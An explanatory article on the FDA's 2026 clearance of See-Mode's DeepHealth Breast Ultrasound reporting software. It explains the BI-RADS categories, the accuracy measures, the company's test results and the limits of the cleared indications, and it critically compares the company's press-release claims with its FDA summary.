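# DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound, the AI reading tool the FDA cleared in July 2026

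## What was cleared, and what a breast ultrasound exam involves

On 28 July 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound. The software marks a lesion on breast ultrasound images, describes it in radiologists' standard vocabulary and drafts a report, which a physician checks and signs. The clearance is a 510(k), the FDA's permission to sell a device because it is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. According to the agency's database entry, *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026), the FDA received the application on 30 January, so the review took just under six months. FDA documents call the software See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast, or SMART-B.

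DeepHealth announced the clearance on 30 July. *DeepHealth Receives FDA Clearance for AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound* (Axente, 2026), written for the company, reports more than 98% accuracy in localizing breast lesions, an 8% improvement in sensitivity for cancer, and a 37% cut in the time radiologists spend on interpretation. Most coverage followed in early August and repeated these figures. *DeepHealth Receives FDA 510(k) Clearance for AI-Driven Breast Ultrasound Automation* (Pennic, 2026) led with the time saving. Healthcare Dive added that the company had not yet published its full results.

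These three claims still need to be tested. They all come from the company's own study, in which 16 radiologists read the same cases with and without the software. The 98% figure is for locating lesions, so it does not mean that the software catches 98% of cancers. FDA (2026) published its clearance letter with a summary by the manufacturer, See-Mode. The summary includes data for the first two figures but no reading times. It also reports a 4.4% fall in the radiologists' specificity (roughly, they raised more false alarms), which the press release leaves out.

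### The companies behind it

See-Mode Technologies of Melbourne makes the software and holds the clearance. DeepHealth, of Somerville, Massachusetts, distributes it in the United States. RadNet, a chain of more than 400 US outpatient imaging centers, owns both companies and plans to install the software in its own centers. RadNet will therefore both profit from sales and be a large user, which is relevant when it reports how well the product works in practice.

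See-Mode was founded in 2017, according to Radiology Business' *RadNet enters ultrasound AI, acquiring imaging vendor See-Mode Technologies*. Its founders, Milad Mohammadzadeh and Sadaf Monajemi, studied engineering in Singapore, and the company has since had a presence in both Singapore and Australia. The FDA addressed its letter about an earlier See-Mode product to a Singapore company (FDA, 2024) and sent its 2026 letter to Melbourne.

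That earlier product, SMART-T, detects thyroid nodules and classifies each one under TI-RADS, the thyroid counterpart of the breast reporting system described below. The FDA cleared it on 9 September 2024, according to the 510k Database entry *K240697 See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Thyroid (SMART-T)*. RadNet tried it at 12 centers, then bought See-Mode and announced the completed purchase on 4 June 2025. By then See-Mode could sell its breast software in Canada, Singapore, Australia and New Zealand, but not in the United States.

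RadNet bought See-Mode partly to increase capacity. Axente (2025), in *RadNet, Inc. Acquires See-Mode Technologies for Innovation in AI-Powered Ultrasound Diagnostics*, quoted RadNet's chief executive, Howard Berger, as saying that demand exceeded the available appointments on many of the chain's more than 900 ultrasound units. Berger credited the thyroid software with cutting scan time by up to 30%, again based on the company's own data. The 37% reduction now claimed for the breast software is in interpretation time, which frees the radiologist, while shorter scans free the sonographer and the room.

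### How the exam works

A handheld probe sends high-frequency sound into the breast and records the echoes, which the ultrasound machine turns into an image. Clear fluid returns no echoes and looks black, fat looks gray, and fibrous tissue looks brighter.

The patient lies partly turned to one side with an arm raised, which thins the breast under the probe. A sonographer, the technologist who does the scanning, moves the probe over the area while watching a live image and adjusting its brightness, depth and focus. When something looks abnormal, the sonographer freezes and saves the image. *CAR Practice Guidelines on Breast Imaging and Interventions* (Fienberg, Crivellaro and colleagues, 2026), the Canadian radiologists' guideline, requires two perpendicular views of any lesion and at least one set of images without calipers, the on-screen marks used for measuring. The sonographer also types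 labels onto the image giving the breast (left or right), the position on an imaginary clock face, the distance from the nipple and the direction of the probe. These labels and measurements are often saved as pixels in the image, so software has to read them from the picture.

A radiologist then interprets the saved images, sometimes after the patient has gone home. In its standard for diagnostic breast ultrasound, the American College of Radiology (ACR), the main US professional body in the field, prefers scanning and interpretation in real time "because ultrasound is operator dependent". It accepts remote reading in specific situations where patients would otherwise have no access to imaging. Fienberg and colleagues also want the radiologist on site if possible, but concede that Canada's distances often rule it out.

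The images from a handheld breast ultrasound depend on the person performing it. A mammogram records the whole breast in standard views, but a handheld ultrasound saves only the frames the sonographer chooses, so if the sonographer passes over a small cancer, there may be no image of it for anyone to read. Technique can also change what a lesion looks like. *BI-RADS v2025 Manual*, an illustrated guide for radiologists by Schijf and Smithuis, describes a patch of normal glandular tissue that looks like a dark mass under light pressure from the probe and no longer does when the pressure is increased.

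This limits what reading software can fix. Jason McKellop, who directs women's imaging for RadNet in California, said in the announcement that operator dependence leads to variability in image acquisition, interpretation and reporting, and that the software will bring more standardization. That is plausible for interpretation and reporting, but harder for acquisition, because the software starts from images somebody has already taken. Automated whole-breast ultrasound, in which a machine makes the sweep, addresses acquisition more directly. But Fienberg and colleagues confine it to supplemental screening, and any suspicious area it finds still requires a return visit for a handheld scan.

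### When doctors use it

Mammography usually comes first. Ultrasound then helps radiologists work out what a lump is, or what caused a shadow on the mammogram or MRI scan. They also use it to guide biopsy needles. Ultrasound is the first test for some patients, including women under 30 who have a lump and are not at high risk of breast cancer, and women who are pregnant or breastfeeding. An exam of a patient who already has a symptom or a finding is a diagnostic exam, the kind named in the software's clearance.

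In a screening exam, the patient has no symptoms and the sonographer has to search the entire breast. Screening ultrasound supplements mammography, mostly for women with dense breasts, in whom mammograms miss more cancers. Schijf and Smithuis write that demand has grown since 2013 as laws requiring clinics to tell women about their breast density have spread. Fienberg and colleagues stress that screening ultrasound does not replace mammography, and they want any facility that offers it to be able to do mammography too.

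### BI-RADS categories and descriptors

Breast radiologists report their findings using the ACR's Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System (BI-RADS). They first describe the lesion in standard terms, then assign it a category from 0 to 6, which determines what normally happens to the patient next. The software proposes both the descriptive terms and the category.

The table gives the categories that matter for the software. The risks and actions follow ACR's *Ultrasound Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), except that the form treats category 4 as a single band from 2% to 95%. Radiologists customarily divide that band at 10% and 50%.

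| Category | Meaning | Chance of cancer | Usual action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Benign | Essentially 0% | Routine screening |
| 3 | Probably benign | Above 0%, up to 2% | Repeat imaging in 6 months, or continued surveillance at 12 |
| 4A | Low suspicion | Above 2%, up to 10% | Biopsy |
| 4B | Moderate suspicion | Above 10%, up to 50% | Biopsy |
| 4C | High suspicion | Above 50%, below 95% | Biopsy |
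| 5 | Highly suggestive of cancer | 95% or more | Biopsy |

The remaining categories are 0 (the assessment is incomplete), 1 (there is nothing to report) and 6 (a biopsy has already proved cancer).

For the patient, the line between 3 and 4A matters most, because it determines whether she comes back in six months or has a needle biopsy, even though at least 90% of 4A lesions are benign. A shift from 4B to 4C makes everyone more worried, but she has a biopsy either way.

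Five descriptors feed into that judgment. None settles it alone, and the leanings below, drawn largely from Schijf and Smithuis, have plenty of exceptions.

| Descriptor | What it describes | Leans benign | Leans suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | The overall form of the mass | Oval | Irregular |
| Orientation | How the mass lies relative to the skin | Parallel (wider than tall) | Not parallel (taller than wide) |
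| Margin | The edge of the mass | Circumscribed (sharp all the way round) | Indistinct, angular, microlobulated (finely rippled) or spiculated (with lines radiating outward) |
| Echo pattern | How bright the inside is, compared with fat | Anechoic (black, as in a simple cyst); hyperechoic (brighter than fat) | A mixture of solid and fluid parts |
| Posterior features | The tissue directly behind the mass | Enhancement (brighter), if the mass is a cyst | Shadowing (darker) |

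Many lesions don't fit clearly into one of these columns. A hypoechoic mass, darker than fat but not black, may be a fibroadenoma (a common benign lump) or an invasive cancer. Enhancement behind a solid mass doesn't rule out cancer, because some high-grade cancers also produce it.

The vocabulary itself has just changed. ACR (2025) announced the current edition, BI-RADS v2025, on 1 December 2025; the one before it dates from 2013. The categories keep their structure, as Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, confirm in their review, but several ultrasound terms are different. A side-by-side comparison from ACR (2025) sets them out:

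- "Lobulated" is now a fourth shape, for a generally oval mass with one or more indentations.
- "Complex cystic and solid" has become "mixed solid and cystic".
- "Combined pattern", for a mass with both shadowing and enhancement behind it, is gone. Any shadowing now counts as shadowing.
- "Non-mass lesion" is a new type of finding: an area that clearly differs from normal tissue but has no definite shape or edge.

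See-Mode tested its software on the older 2013 terms. Its summary gives results for "combined pattern" and "complex cystic & solid", and has no "lobulated" class. This is mostly an inconvenience for a clinic that has moved to v2025, because the radiologist can edit the draft report before signing it. For example, the radiologist would need to correct the shape given for a gently lobulated mass, which counted as oval under the 2013 rules.

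Non-mass lesions are a more serious gap. Minichetti and colleagues cite malignancy rates of roughly 10% to 54% for them, well within the range where biopsy is recommended. Two of the software's five descriptors, shape and margin, do not apply to these lesions, and the summary includes no separate results for non-mass lesions.

### Four measures of accuracy

Tests of a tool like this one reduce the categories to a yes or no. A lesion rated 4A or higher counts as suspicious, and one rated 2 or 3 does not. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 women have a diagnostic ultrasound and 100 of them have cancer.

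| | Cancer | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (4A or higher) | 90 | 360 | 450 |
| Not flagged (2 or 3) | 10 | 540 | 550 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the reading flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of benign cases that it does not flag, here 540 of 900, or 60%. Both are needed to judge a reading, because a radiologist who flagged every lesion would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity.

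The other two measures start from the result, which a patient would want because she knows her result before her diagnosis. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that are cancer, here 90 of 450, or 20%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that are benign, here 540 of 550, or about 98%.

Predictive values depend heavily on how common cancer is in the group. If 500 of the 1,000 women had cancer and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, PPV would rise from 20% to 69% and NPV would drop to 86%. Companies often test on sets of cases with far more cancers than a clinic would see. See-Mode did this, so its summary recalculates both values for a population in which 10% of patients have cancer.

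The announced 8% gain is almost certainly 8 percentage points, and the 4.4% loss of specificity 4.4 points, because See-Mode writes the gap between two percentages as a plain percentage in its summary. Among the 1,000 women in the same table, changes of that size would mean eight more cancers flagged and about 40 more women flagged who do not have cancer.

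## Reading one exam with the software, from saved images to signed report

In this invented example, a 28-year-old woman has a lump in her right breast. The sonographer finds an oval mass, saves images of it in two perpendicular views, measures it and types "RT BREAST 10:00 4 CM FN" on the image (10 o'clock, 4 cm from the nipple). The software then finds the mass, describes it, reads the typed label and fills in a draft report before a radiologist signs it. Mistakes can occur at any of these steps, and some are much easier to spot than others.

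### How the images reach the software

The ultrasound machine saves the images as DICOM files, the standard format for medical images. See-Mode's FDA summary describes a program that runs in a browser on an ordinary computer and accepts these files from any DICOM-compliant scanner.

See-Mode's brochure *AI-Enhanced Breast & thyroid ultrasound reporting*, which predates the US clearance, describes the workflow. After the exam, the clinic's image archive (PACS) sends the images to the software, which analyzes them and produces a worksheet with a diagram and a breakdown of each lesion. Sonographers otherwise fill in this form themselves. The sonographer corrects and finalizes the worksheet, and the findings then go into the radiologist's report template. Imaging Technology News' *AI-Powered Breast Ultrasound Receives FDA Clearance* (2026) reports that DeepHealth still promises sonographers less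 paperwork.

The sonographer's review is a useful first check because the patient may still be in the building, but it can't replace the radiologist's review. See-Mode lists only qualified interpreting physicians as intended users of the breast software's output. Its 2024 FDA summary for the thyroid product also lists technicians.

The reviewer has to read the worksheet closely. The brochure prints a sample worksheet from a thyroid exam, probably made up. Its typed comment puts the largest nodule at 37 mm and suggests TI-RADS 4, but the itemized list on the same page gives 25.3 mm and a rating of 5.

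### How the software finds and describes the lesion

The software draws a box around the mass in each of the two views. It then assigns the five BI-RADS descriptors and a category.

See-Mode has disclosed little about how its software does this. Its FDA summaries for the breast and thyroid products mention only "machine learning algorithms", and the company's public papers do not describe which kinds of network the software uses or how they connect. *Deep Learning for Describing Breast Ultrasound Images with BI-RADS Terms* (Carrilero-Mardones, Parras-Jurado and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with similar outputs that shows how such software generally works. It combines a detection network, a classification network, a simple statistical model and a few written rules.

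The detection network looks at the whole image and proposes boxes, each with a confidence score. The user sees only the boxes that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more lesions but also marks more normal tissue. In the test, the network found 95% of the nodules, and 93% of its boxes contained a real nodule. The system then crops the image to the box. The crop has to include some tissue behind the mass, where shadowing and enhancement appear.

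The classification network passes small filters over the crop, layer after layer. Filters in the early layers typically respond to edges and changes in brightness, and those in later layers to larger patterns. By the end, the crop has become a grid of 14 by 14 cells, with 512 numbers describing each cell. The network gives every cell a weight, with the 196 weights adding up to 1, and takes a weighted average:

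c = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + a₁₉₆f₁₉₆

Here f is the list of 512 numbers for a cell and a is its weight. The weights let a ragged stretch of edge count for more than a featureless patch of interior. The network uses the weighted average, c, to score each word it could use for a descriptor, and picks the word with the highest score. If "oval" scores only slightly higher than "irregular", the draft uses "oval" and doesn't show that the scores were close.

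The network learns what an oval looks like from images that a radiologist has already labeled, rather than from a written rule. Developers repeatedly measure how far its answers are from the labels and adjust its internal numbers to shrink the error. The network therefore learns the radiologist's labeling habits as well as the vocabulary.

Software can derive the BI-RADS category from the image or from the descriptors. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues tried using both, but the category sometimes contradicted the descriptors, which made their radiologist distrust the system. They settled on a formula that uses only the descriptors. See-Mode's thyroid product also uses descriptors, following the TI-RADS points chart. BI-RADS has no such chart, and See-Mode has not disclosed how its breast software derives the category. A buyer should ask, because the method affects whether the category updates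 when a radiologist corrects a descriptor or stays in the draft until somebody changes it.

### What the radiologist can see and change

The radiologist uses the output while reading the images and can change anything in the draft report. The radiologist can delete a box the software has drawn, but cannot move or redraw it. For example, if the software has boxed a lobule of fat next to the mass, the radiologist removes the box and describes the mass by hand. See-Mode doesn't describe a way to point the software at the right spot and have it try again.

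The software doesn't give a separate malignancy score either. BU-CAD, the TaiHao Medical product that See-Mode used as its predicate, does, and it also outlines the lesion and analyzes any region the physician selects. The category is the only measure of suspicion in See-Mode's software, and it is coarse, since a 4A lesion could have a 3% chance of being cancer or a 9% chance.

On its *Breast Solutions* product page, DeepHealth also advertises comparison with earlier exams. This would be valuable for a category 3 lesion, which is scanned again to see whether it has changed. But See-Mode's FDA summary doesn't list this output or report any test of it, so a clinic that wants the feature should ask for evidence that it works.

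### The training data

See-Mode trained the software on more than 35,000 lesions from over 12 institutions in several parts of the world. See-Mode does not state who labeled the lesions or how many were cancers. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues had far fewer examples, 749 nodules, all labeled by one radiologist.

See-Mode also took all its test cases from institutions or sources that had supplied no training data. This avoided having copies of an image in both the training set and the test set, which makes the software look better than it is. In one widely used public collection, 150 images had a near-identical copy, and six of those images appeared as both benign and malignant.

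The training images came from scanners made by GE Healthcare, Philips, Toshiba, Hitachi, Samsung, Canon and Siemens, among others. The test images came from Acuson, Fujifilm, GE, Hitachi, Philips, Toshiba and Mindray machines. Some of these names overlap, since Acuson is a Siemens brand and Canon bought Toshiba's medical business. See-Mode reports similar performance trends across the manufacturers it tested but gives no figures. That report doesn't cover Samsung scanners, which appear only in the training list.

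### How accurate each part is on its own

See-Mode tested the software alone, without a radiologist, on 972 patients, including the 589 in its reader study. Two expert radiologists had labeled the lesions, and a third settled disagreements. The software located 98.6% of the lesions by See-Mode's criterion. Its "overall standalone performance" on BI-RADS category was 75.8%. For the descriptors, See-Mode reported accuracy for each possible answer. The last column below shows how the 16 radiologists in the reader study did without the software. They read only the 589 cases, so the comparison is rough.

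| Descriptor | Answer | Software alone | Radiologists alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | Round | 92.1% | 92.6% |
| | Irregular | 75.4% | 75.3% |
| | Oval | 73.6% | 79.1% |
| Orientation | Parallel | 82.3% | 77.6% |
| | Not parallel | 82.4% | 76.3% |
| Margin | Circumscribed | 68.6% | 75.8% |
| | Angular | 58.6% | 79.7% |
| | Indistinct | 85.9% | 55.6% |
| | Microlobulated | 82.8% | 85.5% |
| | Spiculated | 85.4% | 89.1% |
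| Echo pattern | Anechoic | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| | Complex cystic and solid | 94.1% | 95.0% |
| | Heterogeneous | 82.7% | 81.5% |
| | Hyperechoic | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| | Hypoechoic | 61.6% | 75.5% |
| | Isoechoic (as bright as fat) | 80.0% | 94.3% |
| Posterior features | None | 72.4% | 77.7% |
| | Enhancement | 80.2% | 90.4% |
| | Shadowing | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| | Combined pattern | 91.5% | 89.8% |

The software scored below the unaided radiologists on 13 of the 20 answers. It scored higher than they did on orientation and much higher on indistinct margins. Its weakest results were for angular margins and hypoechoic masses. It also scored nine points lower than the radiologists on anechoic, the pattern of a simple cyst, which Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues found to be the easiest kind of lesion for software to describe.

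These percentages are hard to interpret because they are class-wise: each answer becomes its own yes-or-no question. For "hyperechoic", the software is right if it uses the word for a hyperechoic lesion, and also if it avoids the word for any other lesion. When an answer is rare, almost all the credit comes from avoiding it. Suppose that 2% of the 972 lesions, or 19, were hyperechoic:

| Invented software | Hyperechoic lesions found | Wrong answers | Accuracy |
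|---|---|---|---|
| Never uses the word | 0 of 19 | 19 of 972 | 98.0% |
| Misses most, but raises no false alarms | 7 of 19 | 12 of 972 | 98.8% |

The invented software in the second row misses 12 of the 19 hyperechoic lesions but still scores 98.8%. That matches the real software's score for hyperechoic, the highest See-Mode reports. The real software may find far more of these lesions, but we can't tell from its score because See-Mode doesn't report how many lesions of each kind the test contained.

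The same arithmetic makes the angular result look worse. Software that never labeled a margin "angular" would score above 58.6% unless more than 41% of the lesions had angular margins. If fewer did, many of the errors must have been false alarms, where the software reported angles that the experts did not see. An angular margin is a suspicious feature, so a radiologist should check that label closely.

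The 75.8% for BI-RADS category seems to be an average over six yes-or-no questions per lesion, one for each category from 2 to 5, rather than the share of lesions for which the software picked the experts' category. If it were that share, the 95% confidence interval for 972 lesions would run from about 73% to 78.5%. See-Mode reports 74.8% to 76.7%, roughly a third as wide. With such an average, the software would still get four of the six answers right on a lesion it put in the wrong category, because only the true category and the chosen one count as errors. If all six categories counted equally, a score of 75.8% would mean an exact match for only about 27% of lesions. See-Mode weighted its average, so the real share is probably higher, but it has not published that number.

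See-Mode was clearer about its thyroid software, which exactly matched the experts' TI-RADS level for 63.8% of nodules, compared with 51.1% for radiologists working without it. A similar figure for the breast software would be more useful than the 75.8%.

Exact agreement is a demanding standard because experts often disagree with each other. Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues pooled earlier studies that measured this with Cohen's kappa, a score that is 0 when two readers agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Radiologists scored 0.60 on orientation but only 0.35 on echo pattern and 0.34 on margin. Even when the same radiologist described the same margins twice, the score was only 0.59. The software's two lowest scores are for a margin and an echo pattern, so a different panel of experts would probably have agreed with it on some of the cases counted as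 errors.

Kappa also corrects for answers that are right only because they are common. The network built by Carrilero-Mardones and colleagues got orientation right in 85% of test nodules and shape in 79%, but its kappa was lower for orientation (0.60) than for shape (0.64) because most masses are parallel. See-Mode reports no kappa for its software.

Reading the sonographer's text is a simpler task, and the results are better. The software uses optical character recognition (OCR) to convert the letters and digits in the image to text. On 1,240 images from 12 sites that had no part in its development, it read 99.0% of anatomical labels and 98.1% of measurements correctly. A label such as "Right Breast" counted as correct only if both words were right. See-Mode does not report separate results for the clock position or the distance from the nipple, both of which the next sonographer needs to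 find the same lesion.

Small error rates add up over a report. If a report includes three measurements of a lesion and the errors are independent, about one report in 18 will have at least one measurement missing or wrong. Errors are probably more common on images with cluttered or faint text, so they would affect fewer reports than that. A wrong digit is harder to notice than a missing number.

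### How the draft report is made

There are two main ways to turn findings into a report. One is to fill a structured template, in which the wording is fixed and the software puts a value in each slot. This prevents the software from adding unplanned sentences, though it can still enter a wrong value.

The other is to have a language model write free text, choosing each word based on the image and the words so far. *Automated Radiological Report Generation from Breast Ultrasound Images* (2026) describes this approach, using 256 scans, and *An Explainable Multimodal Framework for Breast Ultrasound Report Generation Using Vision-Language Transformers* (2026) is another example. Free text reads more naturally and can cover things a template has no slot for, but the model can also fluently describe something that isn't in the image.

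Some template systems also use a language model, but for a narrower job. *Semiautomated breast ultrasound report generation using multimodal large language models* (Azhar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes one that uses the model to read the size and location from the image, then puts them into a fixed sentence and leaves the BI-RADS category blank for the radiologist. See-Mode's software proposes the category as well.

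The FDA summary describes the first method. See-Mode writes that the software makes a "structured report" from the image analysis and the text on the images, and mentions no language model. This fits the brochure, which says the software fills in the radiologist's existing template, in dictation systems such as PowerScribe or M\*Modal, with the findings and a preliminary impression (the short conclusion that referring doctors read first). The software is not meant to recommend a course of action, so advice such as "biopsy" has to come from the radiologist. For other kinds of ultrasound exam, it can still fill in a report with the measurements and labels it reads.

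These findings may go to Reporting Pro, a separate DeepHealth product that does use generative AI. It handles reporting for all kinds of scans, including ultrasound. According to *DeepHealth Launches Reporting Pro, Bringing AI Automation to Radiology Reporting* (Axente, 2026), it takes in findings and measurements from DeepHealth's own tools and other companies', organizes them and drafts an impression, adapting to the radiologist's feedback over time. DeepHealth launched it commercially in June 2026, and RadNet is installing it widely.

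A clinic that uses both products could therefore get a report with findings from the cleared software and an impression from a generative model. See-Mode's FDA tests cover only the findings. Reporting Pro also checks for missing or inconsistent information before the radiologist signs, according to DeepHealth's product page, *Reporting Pro*. This check could catch a report that has "left" in one line and "right" in another, but it is less likely to catch a wrong measurement that is the same throughout.

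Image analysis and report writing are also merging elsewhere in radiology. According to Healthcare Dive, tools from Aidoc and Cognita that read chest X-rays and draft the reports have the FDA's breakthrough device designation, which is meant to speed up development and review.

### Where mistakes can enter

For the 28-year-old with the lump, the draft might look like this (the wording is invented):

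> Right breast, 10 o'clock, 4 cm from the nipple: oval mass, 1.4 × 0.9 × 1.1 cm. Parallel orientation, angular margin, hypoechoic, no posterior features. BI-RADS 4A.

The radiologist has to check every item in it against the images. The table follows the exam in order.

| Step | Possible mistake | Who could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The sonographer misses a second mass and saves no image of it | The sonographer during the exam, or a radiologist who rescans the patient or sees the mass on another scan |
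| Labeling | The sonographer types "LT" for the right breast | The sonographer on the worksheet, or the radiologist from the referral or a mammogram |
| Finding the lesion | The box is on normal tissue beside the mass | The radiologist, who deletes the box and describes the mass by hand |
| Describing it | "Angular" for a sharp, smooth margin | The radiologist, by looking at the edge in both views |
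| Choosing the category | 4A for a mass that should be a 3, or the reverse | The radiologist, by weighing the descriptors and the patient's history |
| Reading the text | 1.4 cm becomes 1.1 cm | The sonographer or the radiologist, by comparing the draft with the numbers on the image |
| Writing the impression | The conclusion leaves out a finding or contradicts it | The radiologist before signing |

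The software can work perfectly and still pass on the sonographer's labeling mistake. See-Mode scored its text recognition against what the sonographer had typed, so correctly reading "LT" as "LT" counts as a success even when the lump is in the right breast. Comparing the draft with the image won't reveal the mistake because both contain it. The radiologist needs a source outside the ultrasound images, such as the referral.

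Suppose the radiologist sees that the edge of the mass is sharp all the way round and changes "angular" to "circumscribed". An oval, parallel, circumscribed mass in a woman of 28 is probably a fibroadenoma, so the radiologist may well decide on category 3 and a repeat scan in six months. But changing the category is a separate decision. If the radiologist corrects only the margin and the category stays at 4A, the signed report will describe a mass that looks benign and still recommend a biopsy.

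The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the software calls a slightly angular cancer "circumscribed" and proposes category 3, a radiologist who trusts the draft too readily could delay the diagnosis by six months. The description and category would match, so the radiologist would have to notice the angle in the image to catch the mistake.

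## Which patients and exams the clearance covers

The clearance covers a 28-year-old with a lump, because she has a mass and a doctor sent her for a diagnostic ultrasound. It does not cover a woman without symptoms who has a screening ultrasound because her breasts are dense, although a buyer who read only the press release might assume it does. The wording is unclear for some other patients, such as a woman with three masses.

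That wording is the "indications for use", a short statement attached to the clearance letter. The FDA found the software equivalent to its predicate only for the uses in this statement, so DeepHealth may not market it for others. US law generally lets doctors use a device outside its indications (off-label use), but the FDA has not reviewed the software for those uses.

### What substantial equivalence means

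The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, normally need premarket approval, which requires the manufacturer to show directly that the device is safe and effective. DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound is in class II, where a 510(k) submission is usually enough. The manufacturer must file it at least 90 days before putting the device on the market, according to the FDA's guidance *The 510(k) Program* (2014).

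In a 510(k), the manufacturer compares its device with a predicate. The FDA accepts the two as substantially equivalent if they have the same intended use and the same technological characteristics. If only the technology differs, the manufacturer needs data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate, and the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions. A successful 510(k) results in a clearance, which FDA rules forbid a company to present as an official approval.

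See-Mode chose BU-CAD (K210670), which the FDA cleared in December 2021, as its predicate. It also named its own thyroid software, SMART-T (K240697), as a reference device. A reference device can support part of the argument, such as a test method, but the applicant must show equivalence to the predicate.

| | DeepHealth Breast Ultrasound | BU-CAD | SMART-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Have soft tissue breast lesions; referred for a diagnostic ultrasound | Have soft tissue breast lesions suspicious for cancer; referred for a further diagnostic ultrasound | Adults of 22 or over referred for a thyroid ultrasound |
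| Users | Trained interpreting physicians | Trained interpreting physicians | Trained medical professionals, including technicians |
| Lesions | One, in two perpendicular views | One, in up to two perpendicular views | Nodules, with no stated limit |
| Marks on the image | Box | Box and outline | Box |
| Category | BI-RADS | BI-RADS | TI-RADS |
| Separate malignancy score | No | Yes | No |

The only difference from BU-CAD that See-Mode lists under that heading in its summary is that its software doesn't give a malignancy score. This difference is easy for the FDA to accept because it leaves one fewer claim to test.

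The two products' indications differ in ways that could matter to a clinic, although See-Mode describes them as the same. BU-CAD is for patients with lesions "suspicious for breast cancer". See-Mode's statement omits those words, so it could include a woman with an obvious simple cyst. BU-CAD also has exclusions, which are listed in Innolitics' *BU-CAD*, a consultancy's copy of the FDA record. Physicians are not to use the product on the site of earlier surgery, or on images with Doppler (a color display of blood flow), elastography (a map of stiffness) or other overlays.

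See-Mode's indications contain no such exclusions. Surgical scars can look very much like cancer. The software may read them correctly, but the summary includes no results for them, so a clinic that follows many women after breast surgery should ask how well it performs on scars.

A series of clearances based on equivalence can also link very different products. BU-CAD's predicates were Transpara, which reads mammograms, and QuantX, which reads breast MRI scans. BU-CAD was later the predicate for See-Mode's thyroid software, although BU-CAD does not read thyroid scans. If the FDA required only resemblance, a chain like this would be weak evidence that the newest product works.

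### The tests this type of software must pass

Software that both finds and characterizes lesions must meet extra requirements, called special controls, under 21 CFR 892.2090. Innolitics' *See-Mode Augmented Reporting Tool, Breast (SMART-B)* reprints them in full. The manufacturer must measure how the software performs by itself, including how accurately it locates lesions. It must also show that physicians detect or diagnose disease better with the software than without it. The physicians in that comparison must resemble the intended users in training, certification and experience.

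The test cases must resemble the patients clinics normally see. Manufacturers may add cases from important groups, such as patients with cancer, so that each group is large enough to give a usable result.

The regulation requires improved "detection and/or diagnostic performance", but it sets no minimum improvement and does not require every measure to improve. See-Mode's main measure was a combined score for locating lesions and rating how suspicious they are. That score rose, and the FDA cleared the tool even though specificity fell.

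See-Mode also set targets for the software working alone. Sensitivity had to be at least 85%, but specificity only had to fall in the range expected of similar cleared devices. If those devices raise many false alarms, a new one can do the same and still meet that target.

The labeling rules may be the most useful part for a clinic. The labeling must describe the compatible scanners and imaging protocols, how physicians should read exams with the software, and any training they need. It must also warn when the software may fail, such as with poor image quality or particular groups of patients. See-Mode's public summary doesn't list these warnings, so a buyer should ask DeepHealth for the full labeling before signing a contract.

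The review took 179 days, compared with 291 for BU-CAD, according to dates in the FDA database. The 2026 clearance letter lists the date of receipt as 30 June, not 30 January, probably because See-Mode sent its last set of answers then. The FDA often puts an application on hold while it waits for more information. Carey reports in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency checked several years of clearances for one type of detection or diagnosis software and found it had put every application on hold, each time partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results.

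See-Mode may have to file another 510(k) when it updates the software. The FDA database lists no authorized "predetermined change control plan", an agreement that lets a manufacturer make specified changes without filing again. Retraining the software to recognize the new BI-RADS v2025 terms would probably require a new filing.

### The indications, phrase by phrase

The software assists "trained interpreting physicians", meaning doctors who read ultrasound images. Most will be radiologists, but the phrase could also include a breast surgeon who reads scans. All 16 readers in See-Mode's study were board-certified radiologists, so there is no evidence on how surgeons perform with it. See-Mode specifies that physicians use the output while they read the images. A clinic where radiologists opened only the exams the software flagged as suspicious would be going beyond that specified use.

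The clearance covers only patients with "soft tissue breast lesions". The phrase clearly includes an ordinary mass, but it is less clear whether it includes the non-mass lesions that BI-RADS v2025 has added, or an enlarged lymph node in the armpit. All 972 patients in See-Mode's standalone test had a lesion, so the test measured how well the software puts a box around a lesion, but not how often it puts one on a normal breast.

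The indications don't specify sex or age. A man with a breast lump fits the wording, but every patient in the tests was a woman aged 21 or over. Only 11.6% of the patients in the standalone test, or about 113 women, were under 40. See-Mode reports similar trends across age groups but gives no separate figures, so there is little evidence of how well the tool works for a woman of 28.

A physician must also be referring these patients for a "diagnostic ultrasound examination". This phrase leaves out screening.

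The software helps locate a lesion from "two orthogonal [perpendicular] views of a single lesion". Read strictly, See-Mode's wording excludes an exam with only one usable image, which BU-CAD's wording of "up to two" views allows. See-Mode doesn't explain how the software chooses the two views when the sonographer has saved more than two images.

Finally, physicians should not base decisions about a patient's care "solely" on the software's analysis. If the software proposes 4A for a mass the radiologist would have put in category 3, the radiologist can look again, notice an irregular edge and recommend a biopsy. Recommending a biopsy only because the draft lists 4A would break the rule, as would canceling a follow-up scan only because the draft lists 2. A signed report doesn't show whether the radiologist relied only on the software, so the safeguard depends on the radiologist's habits.

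A separate paragraph of the indications allows the software to read measurements and labels from "further ultrasound studies" and put them into a structured report. This function does not require a lesion or a diagnostic referral, so the most natural reading is that a clinic could use it for screening exams, even though the lesion analysis does not cover such exams.

### How the press release describes it

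The clearance is for locating lesions in patients who have them. In the announcement, Axente wrote that the software helps physicians localize "the presence or absence of suspicious soft-tissue lesions", but See-Mode's tests included no lesion-free patients, so the company could not have measured how reliably the software recognizes that no lesion is present.

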